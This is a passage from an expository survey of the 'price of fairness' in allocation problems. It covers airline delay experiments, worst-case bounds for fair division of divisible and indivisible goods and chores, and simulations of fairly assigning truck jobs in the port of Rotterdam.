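### Four airlines on two days of bad weather

To test these choices, Bertsimas and colleagues returned to the problem of dividing flight delays among airlines. They modelled one day of traffic for four airlines, with about 4,000 flights and 54 airports, using historical schedules and actual flight times. The results cover 13 May 2005 and 27 July 2006, when bad weather disrupted flights across the United States.

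The Federal Aviation Administration's existing method, ration by schedule, served flights in their originally scheduled order. An airline's utility in the model is the delay it avoids compared with that method, and a minute of delay in the air counts as one and a half minutes on the ground. On the first day, the four airlines had 46,821 minutes of delay under the existing method. The utilitarian optimum saved 4,230 of them, about 9%, but one airline saved nothing and another received more than half of the savings. Max-min fairness saved each airline 967.5 minutes, or 3,870 in total.

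The researchers then counted passengers' delays instead of flights'. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so their maximum utilities were also about 1.6 times as high. For such cases, Bertsimas and colleagues provide a limit that depends on ρ, the largest maximum divided by the smallest:

p ≤ 1 − min [ρ^(1/α)x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [ρ^(1/α)x^(1+1/α) + ρ(n − x)x].

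The table sets the losses in the two days' savings against the limits for four players.

| Rule | Flight delay, 2005 | Flight delay, 2006 | Limit | Passenger delay, 2005 | Passenger delay, 2006 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 26.3% |
| α = 1 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 36.6% |
| α = 2 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
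| Max-min | 8.5% | 5.6% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 53.3% |

Counting flights, the losses were between about a sixth and just over a quarter of the limits. The recommended α = 2 lost 7.6% of the possible savings on the first day, and the worst-off airline's saving was only 3.9% below its max-min level. But a manager who used the limits to keep the loss below 20% would have chosen an α of about 0.5 and ruled out max-min fairness, even though it would have lost less than 9% on either day.

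When passengers were counted, the losses were roughly three to five times as large, because giving every airline the same saving moved effort away from the fuller planes. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as fairly close to the worst case, although the losses were only 50% to 62% of the limits for unequal maxima.

The percentages are also shares of the possible savings in flight delay, not of total delay. On the first day, max-min fairness lost 8.5% of those savings, but total delay was only 0.8% higher than at the utilitarian optimum (42,951 minutes instead of 42,591).

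Bertsimas and colleagues considered choosing α from historical data but expected airlines to argue over which days to include. A worst-case limit avoids that argument, and a choice based on it also holds for disruptions nobody has seen before. Two days with the same number of airlines show how strongly the loss depends on what counts as utility, but they can't show how the loss changes as airlines join.

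### Players with unequal maxima

The limit with ρ applies to raw utilities, and under max-min fairness it approaches 100% as ρ grows, even for two players. Comparing each player with their own maximum gives much better protection. For that version of max-min fairness, the 2011 limit is

p ≤ 1 − [4n/(n + 1)²] × (mean maximum/largest maximum).

A and B have maxima of 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so their limit is 1 − (8/9) × (2/3), or 40.7%. But they lose 33.3% when they share the resource equally. Cao and colleagues prove that 33.3% is the tight limit for two players with these maxima, so the problem of A and B is a worst case.

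To see why, suppose that A needs a share a of the resource to reach the maximum of 3, and that B needs all of it to reach 1. Equal fractions of the two maxima give a total of 4/(1 + a), because each player reaches a fraction 1/(1 + a). The utilitarian optimum gives A a share a and B the remainder, for a total of 3 + (1 − a). The ratio of the fair total to the best total is

4/[(1 + a)(4 − a)].

This ratio would be smallest at a = 1.5, but a can't exceed 1, because A could not reach the maximum if it needed more than the whole resource. The worst case is therefore a = 1, where the ratio is 4/6 and the loss is one third.

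One can derive the older limit by assuming that every player has the largest maximum when estimating the best total, while using the true maxima for the fair total. For A and B, this overstates what the utilitarian optimum could gain from B. Cao and colleagues show that the old and new limits coincide if more than half of the players share the largest maximum. The error then disappears because, in the worst case, the utilitarian optimum serves only about half of the players.

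Their general worst case for max-min fairness has the same structure as the two-player one. Order the maxima from L₁, the largest, to Lₙ. The first l players together need a share Y of the resource to reach their maxima, and each of the others needs all of it. The fair and best totals are then

F = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/(Y + n − l),

S = L₁ + … + L_l + (1 − Y)L_(l+1).

Choosing l and Y to make F/S as small as possible gives the tight limit.

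Under proportional fairness, each player in the corresponding problem receives 1/n of the resource. The worst case usually arises when the players whom the utilitarian optimum serves need shares of the resource proportional to the square roots of their maxima.

For two players, the limits depend only on the ratio between the maxima.

| Larger maximum ÷ smaller | Max-min, 2011 limit | Max-min, tight limit | Proportional, tight limit |
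|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 25.9% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 99 | 55.1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Proportional fairness has no advantage in the worst case once one player's maximum is at least twice the other's. The two rules then have the same worst case, a problem like that of A and B in which both rules divide the resource equally.

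The 2011 limit is also too loose to be useful when the ratio is large. Both rules give every player at least 1/n of their own maximum, by the same averaging argument as for equal maxima, so the loss cannot exceed 1 − 1/n. For two players this is 50%, but the 2011 limit is above 50% whenever the ratio is greater than 8.

Later versions of the work by Cao and colleagues, including the one from 2025, prove that 1 − 1/n is the lowest limit on the loss that holds for all possible maxima under both rules. Losses approach this limit when one player has a very large maximum and all the others have tiny ones. With nine players, the limit is 88.9%, compared with 96% for the older max-min formula.

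One unusually productive player raises the limit on the price of fairness far more than one unusually unproductive player. For nine players with equal maxima, the tight limit is 44.4% under proportional fairness and 64% under max-min fairness. If one player's maximum grows far beyond the others', both limits rise towards 88.9%. If one player's maximum shrinks towards zero, they rise only to 48.1% and 68%. The loss can be large with one very productive player because the fair rules move most of the resource away from that player, whereas one unproductive player can take only a limited amount from the other eight.

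Cao and colleagues also compared the old and new limits for 100 players with randomly drawn maxima. They drew 100 sets from normal distributions with a mean of 1, truncated to exclude negative values, and raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.99 across the sets. The two limits started out equal and moved apart as the maxima became more spread out. But with 100 players, the tight limit under max-min fairness has little room to rise, because it is already 96.1% with equal maxima and can't exceed 99%. The limit under proportional fairness starts at 81%, so the spread of the maxima can affect it more.

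## Items that cannot be split: bounds for goods and chores since 2009

The 2011 theorem and its refinements assume a convex utility set, so they do not cover items that must go whole to one player, such as a house, a painting or a night shift. Researchers in fair division, where such items are a standard topic, usually ask whether an allocation meets a condition, such as the absence of envy, instead of looking for the one allocation that maximises a formula. Caragiannis and colleagues worked out the price of three such conditions for divisible and indivisible goods and chores.

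### Three conditions for a fair division

In their model, a player's utility for a set of items is the sum of the player's utilities for each item. Every player's utility for all the items together is 1, so the players have equal maximum utilities, as in the 2011 theorem.

A division among n players is proportional if each player's share is worth at least 1/n to that player. It is envy-free if no player prefers another player's share to their own, and equitable if all players have the same utility. Envy-free divisions are always proportional, because each player values the n shares at 1 in total and values no other share more than their own.

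Proportionality is easy to confuse with proportional fairness, which selects the division with the largest product of utilities. Proportionality instead guarantees each player a minimum, which many divisions may meet.

### Ten districts and a hundred players

Suppose 100 players divide land with ten equal districts. Ten players each want a different district and care about nothing else. The other 90 value all land equally. The largest total value is 10, reached when the first ten players get their districts and the other 90 get nothing.

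Under proportionality, each of the 90 players must get at least a hundredth of the land. That leaves at most a tenth of the land, the area of one district, for the first ten players, so their utilities add up to at most 1. The 90 players add 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The ratio is 10/1.9, or 5.26, and the loss is 81%.

With n players and √n districts, the same calculation gives a ratio of n/(2√n − 1), slightly more than √n/2. This ratio equals the 2011 limit for proportional fairness when that limit is written as a ratio. The totals are also the same as for a row of ten links with ten short flows and 90 long ones.

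Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that the price of proportionality can't grow faster than √n. For 100 players, the argument depends on how many get at least 0.1 in the utilitarian optimum. If at most nine do, the largest total is at most 9 + 91 × 0.1 = 18.1, and every division that satisfies proportionality has a total of at least 1. If ten or more do, each of them can keep a tenth of their share and give the rest to the players who got less than 0.1. Those players can also pool their own land and share it equally. Everyone then has at least 0.01, and the total is at least a tenth of the largest possible.

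This puts the price for 100 players between 5.26 and about 18. The 2011 theorem shows that it is 5.26, because proportional fairness gives every player at least 1/n and has a ratio of at most 5.26. Because proportional fairness maximises the product of utilities, it also prevents envy when goods are divisible. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah point out in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) that the price of envy-freeness therefore also grows like √n. Caragiannis and colleagues had shown only that it was at most n − 1/2.

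The results for two players also match those for convex problems. The price of proportionality is exactly 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, a loss of 6.7%. Cao and colleagues later proved the same tight limit for proportional fairness, with the same worst case. The price of equitability is 9/8, a loss of 11.1%, which matches the limit for max-min fairness.

With more players, equitability reduces total utility more than proportionality does. If about half of the players each want one district and the rest value all land equally, the ratio of the highest possible total utility to the highest total under an equitable division is (n + 1)²/(4n), which is the max-min limit written as a ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most n.

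These divisions may give a player many scattered pieces of land. *The Efficiency of Fair Division with Connected Pieces* (Aumann and Dombb, 2010) calculates the price of fairness when every player must receive a single connected piece, in both the fair division and the best one. For proportionality and envy-freeness, the worst-case ratio is still between √n/2 and √n/2 + 1.

The proof compares an envy-free division with any other connected division. In the envy-free division, no player values another piece more than their own, so a piece worth three times as much to them must overlap at least three of the envy-free pieces. The n envy-free pieces lie in a row with only n − 1 boundaries between them, so only a few players can gain a lot at the same time.

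Equitability reduces total utility more when every player must receive a connected piece. Suppose nine players each want a different tiny spot, with the spots evenly spaced along the land, and a tenth player values all land equally. If the tenth player's piece were much longer than a tenth of the land, it would contain somebody's entire spot and leave that player with nothing. Equitability therefore limits everyone to a utility of about 0.1, for a total of about 1, compared with about 9.1 in the best connected division. If the tenth player could own the land between the spots in separate pieces, all ten players could get almost everything they wanted.

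The table shows how fast the worst-case ratios grow with the number of players. For chores, the ratio is the fair cost divided by the lowest cost.

| What the players divide | Proportionality | Envy-freeness | Equitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible goods | √n | √n | n |
| Divisible goods, connected pieces | √n | √n | n |
| Indivisible goods | n | n | unbounded |
| Divisible chores | n | n or faster | n |
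| Indivisible chores | n | unbounded | unbounded |

The unbounded entries apply to three or more players, except that equitability for chores is unbounded even with two. The difference between √n and n is large. Under proportionality, the worst-case loss reaches 90% with about 380 players when goods are divisible, but with only 11 when they are indivisible.

### When one player's fair share displaces everyone else

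Caragiannis and colleagues give an example for indivisible goods that works like a chain. In a version with three players and five items, each player divides 300 points among the items according to how much they value each one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 200 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 3 | 200 | 0 | 97 |
| Player 3 | 97 | 97 | 106 | 0 | 0 |

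The total is largest, at 691 points, when player 1 gets items 2 and 4, player 2 gets items 3 and 5, and player 3 gets item 1. Player 3 then has 97 points, three short of the proportional share of 100. Everyone can get at least 100 points only if player 3 gets item 3. Player 2 then needs items 2 and 5, which leaves items 1 and 4 for player 1. This reduces the total to 306, a loss of 56%.

With n players, the ratio in such a chain can get arbitrarily close to n − 1 + 1/n, which is also the upper limit. For 100 players, that is a loss of 99%, compared with 81% for divisible goods.

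Often, no allocation of indivisible items is envy-free. If two players want the same painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Caragiannis and colleagues left problems with no envy-free allocation out of their calculations. Bei and colleagues object that such allocations often don't exist unless there are many more items than players, so the calculations exclude situations that arise in practice.

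Leaving out problems that have no fair allocation also makes the prices hard to compare. In the chain of three players, player 1 would envy player 2 under the only proportional allocation. Envy-freeness is stricter than proportionality, so no allocation is envy-free, and the problem counts towards the price of proportionality but not the price of envy-freeness.

Sun and Li (2024), in *Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Chores Fairly*, studied chores arranged in a row, such as maintenance jobs along a railway, where each player does one block. Measured by the cost to the worst-off player, proportionality has a price of 1, meaning that it does not raise that cost. A weaker condition, which lets players leave one chore out of the count, has a price of n/2 for four or more players. When both conditions can be met, the weaker one never raises the cost more than the stricter one does.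 Its price is higher only because it also covers problems that have no proportional allocation.

### Allowing envy over a single item

Bei and colleagues therefore turned to fairness conditions that can always be met. The best known is envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, which allows a player to envy another as long as removing one of the other player's items would end the envy. Players can always reach such an allocation by taking turns to choose their favourite remaining item, a procedure known as round-robin. If someone chooses before you, you may envy them because of their first item, but you like each item you choose at least as much as the one they choose next.

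The example with ten districts also gives a lower bound for EF1. If each district is divided into ten indivisible plots, there are 100 plots for 100 players. Under EF1, each of the 90 players who value all land equally must get a plot. Otherwise somebody else would have at least two, and the player without a plot would still envy them after one was removed. At most ten plots remain for the players who want a district, so the total is again at most 1.9 out of a possible 10.

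Bei and colleagues showed only that the price of EF1 lies between about √n/2 and n. Barman and colleagues proved that it grows as √n. Their method starts from an allocation with a high total value and lines up the items so that each player's share forms a block. Each player first receives the best item in their own block, and an algorithm then assigns more items along the line without violating EF1.

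This result is about large groups. Some round-robin order always achieves a total of at least 1. Combining this with the constants in Barman and colleagues' proof gives a limit of 14√n on the ratio, which is lower than n only when there are more than 196 players. For two players, Bei and colleagues had already narrowed the worst-case loss to between 12.5% and 13.4%.

Barman and colleagues proved the same growth rate for a different guarantee, half of each player's maximin share. This share is the most a player could guarantee by dividing the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. They also showed that the price of EF1 grows linearly with n if players' utilities for the whole set of items are not normalised.

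### The egalitarian rule with indivisible items

Bei and colleagues also calculated the price of the egalitarian rule. For two players, it is exactly 3/2, a worst-case loss of a third of the total value. In their example, both players value item a at 0.5. Player 1 values item b at just under 0.5 and item c at almost nothing, and player 2's values for b and c are swapped. If player 1 gets a and b and player 2 gets c, the total is nearly 1.5 and the worst-off player has nearly 0.5. But the egalitarian rule maximizes the worst-off player's value, which reaches 0.5 only if one player gets a and the other gets b and c. The total is then 1.

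The loss occurs only because item a is indivisible. If the players could share it, each would have a utility of nearly 0.75 and fairness would cause no loss. A coin toss for item a would give them the same expected utilities.

For n players, the price is between n − 1 and n, and the lower bound comes from another chain. Player 1 wants only item 1, which is also player 2's favourite. Player 2's second choice, item 2, is worth almost nothing to them but is player 3's favourite, and so on. The egalitarian rule gives item 1 to player 1, who would otherwise get nothing, and everyone else gets their second choice. With ten players, the total is barely above 1 when it could be nearly 9. In convex problems, by contrast, the max-min ratio for ten players is at most 3.03.

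To prove the upper limit, Bei and colleagues show that the lexicographic form of the rule always achieves a total utility of at least 1. Each player's utilities for all the shares add up to 1, so if the total were lower, every player would value some share more than its owner did. Linking each player to the owner of such a share must create a cycle. Passing the shares around that cycle would give each of them to someone who values it more, so the original allocation could not have been the egalitarian one.

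Maximising the product of utilities gives the same allocation in the chain. Under that rule, the ratio grows no faster than √n for divisible goods, but it can grow at least linearly with n for indivisible goods.

The lexicographic refinement is more important here than in convex problems. If every allocation leaves somebody with nothing, all allocations tie under the simple version of the rule, including one that gives no player anything they want. The strong price of fairness, which uses the least efficient allocation the rule permits, is therefore infinite for three or more players. With the lexicographic version, it grows only linearly with the number of players.

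The price can also stay constant if few players are eligible for each item. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation*, studied problems in which each item can go to only two players, such as a task that only two neighbouring teams can do. Under their fairness condition, a player's items plus one item that went to a rival must be worth at least half the value of all the items open to that player. They construct a fair allocation that remains fair when every contested item goes to the other eligible player. One of these two allocations must achieve at least half of the largest possible total value, so the price is exactly 2 for any number of players.

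### The number of items

Most of these results allow any number of items. Kurz (2014), in *The Price of Fairness for a Small Number of Indivisible Items*, noticed that the examples in which the price of envy-freeness grows linearly with n use roughly n² items, which may be far more than real problems contain. He calculated the price for given numbers of players and items, again considering only problems that have an envy-free allocation.

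When n players divide n items, each player gets exactly one item in an envy-free allocation, and the price of envy-freeness is √n/2 plus or minus a constant. Kurz computed the exact values for small n.

| Players and items | Ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 28.3% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 36.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 40.3% |
| 9 | 1.80 | 44.4% |

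For four and nine players, these losses equal the limits for proportional fairness in convex problems.

With 28 items instead of nine, nine players can lose 72%. In the example by Caragiannis and colleagues, four specialists each want six items of their own, 24 in all. The other five players, the generalists, have the same preferences as one another, valuing each of those 24 items at about 1/36 and each of the four remaining items at about 1/12. The total is largest, at about 4.33, when the specialists get the items they want and the generalists get the other four.

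The generalists will envy one another unless their shares are worth exactly the same. With the utilities in this example, each generalist must therefore get the same number of the four more valuable items. Four items can't be divided equally among five generalists, so they go to the specialists, who have almost no use for them. Each generalist then needs four of the other 24 items, which leaves only one for each specialist. The total falls to 1.22, a ratio of 3.55.

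Kurz proved that the price still grows like √n if the number of items exceeds the number of players by at most a fixed multiple of √n. He left open what happens in between, for example with twice as many items as players.

Round-robin also does better with a moderate number of items. Its worst-case ratio for n players is n, but in the example Bei and colleagues use to show this, it takes ten billion items for the ratio to reach 9.1 with ten players. With m items, the ratio grows no faster than √n × log(mn).

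### What the worst-off player loses

All these prices measure the loss in total utility. Researchers in fair division have also calculated, as a ratio, the loss to the worst-off player, which Bertsimas and colleagues call the price of efficiency.

When a divisible good is split into connected pieces, Aumann and Dombb showed that requiring proportionality doesn't lower the worst-off player's utility, because the egalitarian optimum already gives everyone at least 1/n. Requiring equitability doesn't lower it either, but requiring envy-freeness can reduce it by a factor of n/2. In their example, all players but one have a favourite spot of land worth just over 0.5 to them and a second spot worth just under 0.5. The last player values all land equally. Everyone can have a utility of nearly 0.5 if the last player gets half the land and the players whose favourite spots are in that half accept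 their second choice. But those players would envy the last player. In an envy-free division, the last player can't own anyone's favourite spot and gets only about 1/n of the land.

Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara (2024), in *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, made the same calculation for items that can't be split. Under EF1, the worst-case ratio for the lowest utility is between n − 1 and 2n − 1. It is exactly n if the numbers of items players receive must differ by at most one.

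EF1 can hurt the worst-off player. Suppose ten players divide one large item and many small ones. Player 1 wants only the large item. The small items are worth little to players 2 to 9 and even less to player 10. The egalitarian solution gives player 1 the large item, players 2 to 9 one small item each, and player 10 all the rest. EF1 requires players 2 to 10 to share the small items evenly, which leaves player 10 with about a ninth as much.

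Maximizing total utility can reduce the lowest utility by an arbitrarily large factor, even with two players. Suppose that player 1 values three items at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and player 2 values them at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If player 1 gets the first item and player 2 gets the other two, the total is 1.01 and the lowest utility is 0.5. Giving player 1 the first two items raises the total to its maximum of 1.02 but leaves player 2 with 0.02.

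Maximising the product of utilities limits the worst-off player's loss to half when there are two players, but there is no limit for three or more. Bertsimas and colleagues, however, found a limit for every number of players in convex problems with equal maximum utilities. In Celine and colleagues' three-player example, the ratio can grow without limit, but the absolute loss is small because the worst-off player has almost nothing even under the egalitarian solution. In one version, their utility falls from 0.005 to 0.00005.

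### Chores

Doing all the chores would cost each player 1, and proportionality limits each player's cost to 1/n. A chore's cost to a player doesn't depend on when they do it, unlike the cost of a job that has to wait for a machine.

With divisible chores, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the price of proportionality is between (n + 1)²/(4n) and n. The loss arises when the player with the lowest cost for a job is allowed to do only part of it. Suppose that eight of nine players have a cost of 1 for job 1 and no cost for job 2, while the ninth has costs of 0.2 and 0.8. The total cost is lowest, at 0.2, when the ninth player does job 1 and another player does job 2. But proportionality limits the ninth player to a cost of 1/9, which covers only five ninths of job 1. The others do the rest at five times the cost, and the total rises to 0.56, an increase of 178%.

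With indivisible chores, envy-freeness can increase costs without limit. For goods, a fairness condition that guarantees each of the n players 1/n limits the loss, because the fair total is at least 1 and the largest possible total is at most n. The lowest total cost of a set of chores, however, can be almost zero. In a three-player example by Caragiannis and colleagues, only one player has any cost in the lowest-cost allocation, and that cost can be as small as 0.001. This allocation isn't envy-free, because that player envies another who has no cost. Every envy-free allocation costs at least 1/6, more than 160 times as much.

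Sun, Chen and Doan (2021), in *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores*, adapted EF1 by letting players leave out one of their own chores when comparing bundles. The price of this condition is 5/4 for two players but infinite for three or more. Under a weaker condition, that no player's cost may exceed twice their maximin share, the price for n ≥ 3 players is between (n + 3)/6 and n. A player's maximin share here is the lowest cost they could guarantee for their costliest bundle if they divided the chores into n bundles themselves.

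Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, measure the difference between the fair cost and the lowest cost, because an infinite ratio doesn't tell a decision maker how much the total cost might rise. Under EF1, this difference is at most 1 for any number of players, where 1 is each player's cost of doing all the chores. The same limit holds for equitability up to one item, which requires each player's cost, leaving out one of their chores, to be no higher than anyone else's.

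If the condition must hold whichever chore a player leaves out, the limit rises from 1 to n. In a simple two-player version of the example that proves this, player 1 has costs of 1000, 1 and 2 for three chores, and player 2 has costs of 1, 1000 and 2. The lowest total cost is 4, reached when each player does the chore that costs them 1 and player 1 also does the third. Player 1's cost is then 3 and player 2's is 1. Leaving out the third chore makes their costs equal, so the allocation is equitable up to one item. But if player 1 leaves out the other chore, their cost is 2, which is still higher than player 2's. The only allocations that pass the stricter test make each player do the chore that costs them 1000, which raises the total to 2002.

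## Experiments that varied the number of players and jobs, 2015 to 2023

The bounds for chores come from examples constructed to maximize the price of fairness. Ye and colleagues instead simulated thousands of ordinary working days in the port of Rotterdam and measured how much more the terminals would pay for a fair assignment of truck jobs.

The port was adding container terminals and expected a huge increase in traffic between them. Trucks that bring containers from inland often stand idle between jobs, and the port authority asked researchers to study whether these trucks could move containers between terminals during that time. Each day, trucking companies would tell the terminals how many trucks they had free in each hour and what they would charge for each job. The terminals would then choose the winners and pay them what they had asked.

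If the terminals always took the lowest bids, some companies might go without work day after day and stop bidding. Ye and colleagues therefore gave the terminals three goals, in order of priority: to get as many jobs done as possible, to spread them as evenly as possible over the companies, and to keep the cost down.

### Five jobs and three companies

In the small example with three trucking companies, each company has one truck and can do one job per hour. The fair assignment costs 105 instead of 95. The table shows the price each company asks for each job.

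| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | Job 1: 20 | | | | |
| Company 2 | Job 1: 30 | Job 2: 40, job 3: 25 | | | |
| Company 3 | Job 1: 10 | Job 2: 20, job 3: 20 | Job 3: 25, job 4: 25 | Job 2: 30, job 4: 20 | Job 5: 20 |

The lowest total cost is 95, with company 3 doing all five jobs. Its prices for jobs 1 to 5 are 10, 20, 25, 20 and 20. The total is the same if company 2 does job 3, because company 2 also asks 25 for that job.

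Company 1 can only do job 1. If it gets that job, company 2 can do only one job, because jobs 2 and 3 would both need its truck in hour 2. Company 3 then has to do the other three. In the cheapest fair assignment, company 1 does job 1 for 20, company 2 does job 3 for 25, and company 3 does the rest for 60. The whole 10.5% increase comes from job 1, which costs 20 with company 1 but would have cost 10 with company 3.

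With 50 companies, checking every possibility would take far too long, so Ye and colleagues divide the calculation into two stages. The first stage finds the most even distribution. It treats the jobs as units that flow through a network, first to the hours when a truck is free and then to the companies. Every company starts with a limit of zero jobs. The algorithm raises the limits by one job at a time and recalculates how many jobs the companies can do in total. If a higher limit for one company doesn't increase that total, the algorithm freezes the company's limit. In the example, the limits of companies 1 and 2 freeze at one job, while company 3's rises to three.

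This stage determines the list of job counts, here one, one and three, but assigning those counts to different companies might lower the cost. The second stage finds the lowest-cost fair assignment. It adds just enough imaginary jobs, which cost nothing, to bring every company up to the highest count. The example needs four, in two batches of two, and no company may take more than one from each batch. A standard method for finding the lowest-cost flow then gives every company three jobs, real or imaginary, and the imaginary ones are removed.

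Both stages remain practical for large problems because their running time grows polynomially with the numbers of jobs, companies and hours. That would no longer hold if companies could offer a discount for taking several jobs together. A port manager told the researchers that such savings were very small, so the model omits them.

### Fifty companies and 250 jobs

Ye and colleagues based the numbers in their main experiments on the port. On each simulated day, 50 companies bid for 250 jobs over ten hours, and each job could start in any of three consecutive hours. Bids started at 30 euros, roughly a driver's hourly wage plus the fuel for the longest trip within the port.

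The six scenarios combined three levels of competition with two patterns of cost. Each company had a 25% chance of bidding for any given job under low competition and a 75% chance under high competition. In the mixed scenarios, half the companies bid rarely and half bid often.

When costs were similar, all companies drew their bids at random from 30 to 60 euros. When costs were unequal, half drew from 30 to 50 euros and the other half from 40 to 60. In the mixed scenario with unequal costs, the companies that bid rarely were also the expensive ones.

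Each company had a random number of trucks free each hour, up to 10% of the jobs it had bid for in that hour. A second set of experiments lowered this maximum to 5%. The table shows averages over 100 simulated days for each scenario and capacity.

| Competition and costs | Cheapest total, 10% capacity | Fair total, 10% capacity | Price of fairness, 10% capacity | Price of fairness, 5% capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
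| Low, similar | 7,709 | 7,750 | 0.54% | 0.08% |
| High, similar | 7,510 | 7,510 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Mixed, similar | 7,536 | 7,589 | 0.71% | 1.32% |
| Low, unequal | 8,069 | 8,873 | 9.97% | 0.06% |
| High, unequal | 7,525 | 8,752 | 16.31% | 16.10% |
| Mixed, unequal | 7,524 | 8,781 | 16.70% | 13.81% |

When costs were similar, the price of fairness was almost zero, and it was 2.42% on the worst day. If one company has too many jobs, the terminals can nearly always move one to another company for about the same amount. When costs were unequal, the price reached 17.27% on the worst day.

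### Why the price settles near 16.7%

The lowest bids explain most of the results for unequal costs. Under high competition, about 19 of the 25 cheap companies bid for any given job, so at least one of them nearly always asks for close to 30 euros. The cheapest assignment of 250 jobs therefore costs about 7,500 euros. An even distribution gives each of the 50 companies five jobs, so the expensive companies do 125 of them. Their lowest bids are close to 40 euros, which raises the average cost per job to 35 euros and the total to 8,750, an increase of 16.7%.

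More generally, suppose that a share q of the companies are expensive. If their lowest bids are close to b and those of the cheap companies are close to a, the price of fairness approaches

q(b − a)/a.

This formula also explains why the price is close to zero when costs are similar, since a and b are then equal. The price depends on the mix of companies but not on their number. If only a quarter of the companies were expensive, it would be 8.3%. Using average bids, which are 40 euros for the cheap companies and 50 for the expensive ones, would wrongly suggest an increase of 12.5%.

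The formula assumes that the terminals have plenty of bids and trucks to choose from. Under low competition, the fair assignment cost 35.5 euros per job, about the same as in the other two scenarios with unequal costs. The cheapest assignment cost more than in those scenarios, at 32.3 euros per job, so the price of fairness was lower, at 9.97%.

The experiment's settings suggest why. Under low competition, a company bids for about 62 jobs, each open for three hours, and on average has trucks for 5% of them in each hour, or about nine truck-hours a day. The 25 cheap companies together offer about 235 truck-hours for 250 jobs, and some of those truck-hours fall in quiet hours, so even terminals that cared only about cost would have to hire some expensive trucks.

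With a maximum of 5%, all 50 companies together offer only about 235 truck-hours. In the scenario with low competition and similar costs, the cheapest total averaged 6,478 euros. At 30 euros or more per job, that covers at most 216 jobs, so at least 34 jobs were left undone on an average day. When the terminals need nearly every truck, they have little freedom to distribute the jobs differently, and the fair assignment is often the same as the cheapest one. A price of 0.06% in such a case is therefore little indication of how fair the distribution is.

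This effect is weaker in the mixed scenario with unequal costs, where lowering the maximum from 10% to 5% reduced the price of fairness from 16.70% to 13.81%. The expensive companies had too few trucks to take an equal share, so the fair assignment left more of the work to the cheap companies. Ye and colleagues point out that the degree of fairness therefore differs between scenarios.

### From 50 to 500 jobs

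In the next series, Ye and colleagues kept the number of companies at 50 and increased the number of jobs from 50 to 500 in steps of 50, again with 100 simulated days for each combination and a maximum capacity of 10%.

When costs were similar, the price of fairness fell towards zero as jobs were added. With few jobs, it was as high as 8.88% in the mixed scenario. With 50 jobs, an equal distribution would give every company one job. A company that seldom bids will have bid for only about 12 of them, and the terminals have to give it one even if all its bids are high. With 500 jobs, the same company will have bid for about 125 and needs only ten, so the terminals can choose from its lowest bids.

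When costs were unequal, more bids could not close the 10-euro gap between the two groups' lowest bids. The price of fairness rose with the number of jobs, more under low competition than under high, and levelled off in both cases. Ye and colleagues attribute the rise to fairness moving a growing share of jobs from cheap companies to expensive ones.

The way capacity is set probably contributes to the rise in the price of fairness under low competition. With 50 jobs on offer, a company in this scenario bids for about four in a typical hour, and even the maximum of 10% then rounds down to no trucks. The cheap companies can't take over most of the work, so the cheapest assignment already uses many expensive companies. With more jobs, the cheap companies have more trucks and do most of the work in the cheapest assignment, so a fair assignment requires moving a large part of it back to the expensive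 companies.

In the mixed scenario with unequal costs, the price of fairness fell toward its final level as jobs were added. The expensive companies rarely bid in this scenario, so when jobs are scarce, the terminals often have to accept bids well above 40 euros. With more jobs, these companies' lowest bids get closer to 40 euros.

### From 25 to 100 companies

Ye and colleagues also kept the number of jobs at 250 and simulated 25, 50, 75 and 100 companies. When costs were similar, the price of fairness never exceeded 1.48%. Under low competition with unequal costs, it rose from almost nothing to nearly 13% and then fell slightly.

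The table compares these averages with the truck-hours that the settings imply. The last column shows what the price would be if the terminals could always find bids of 30 euros from cheap companies and 40 from expensive ones.

| Companies | Truck-hours, all companies | Truck-hours, cheap half | Measured price | Price with plentiful bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 235 | about 115 | 0.02% | about 16.7% |
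| 50 | about 470 | about 235 | 9.97% | 16.7% |
| 75 | about 705 | about 350 | 12.86% | about 15% |
| 100 | about 940 | about 470 | 12.08% | 13.3% |

With 25 companies, there are fewer truck-hours than jobs, so the fair assignment is usually the same as the cheapest one. With 50 companies, the terminals have enough trucks to distribute the jobs evenly, but even the cheapest assignment can't give all the work to the cheap companies. With 75, the cheap companies have more truck-hours than there are jobs. The cheapest total then drops much more than the fair total, so the price of fairness rises even though both assignments cost less.

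When the number of companies rose from 75 to 100, the cheapest total fell slightly and the fair total fell more, so the price of fairness dropped by 0.78 percentage points. With 50 companies, the standard deviation between simulated days was 1.19 points, which gives a 100-day average a standard error of about 0.12 points. If the spread was similar with more companies, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

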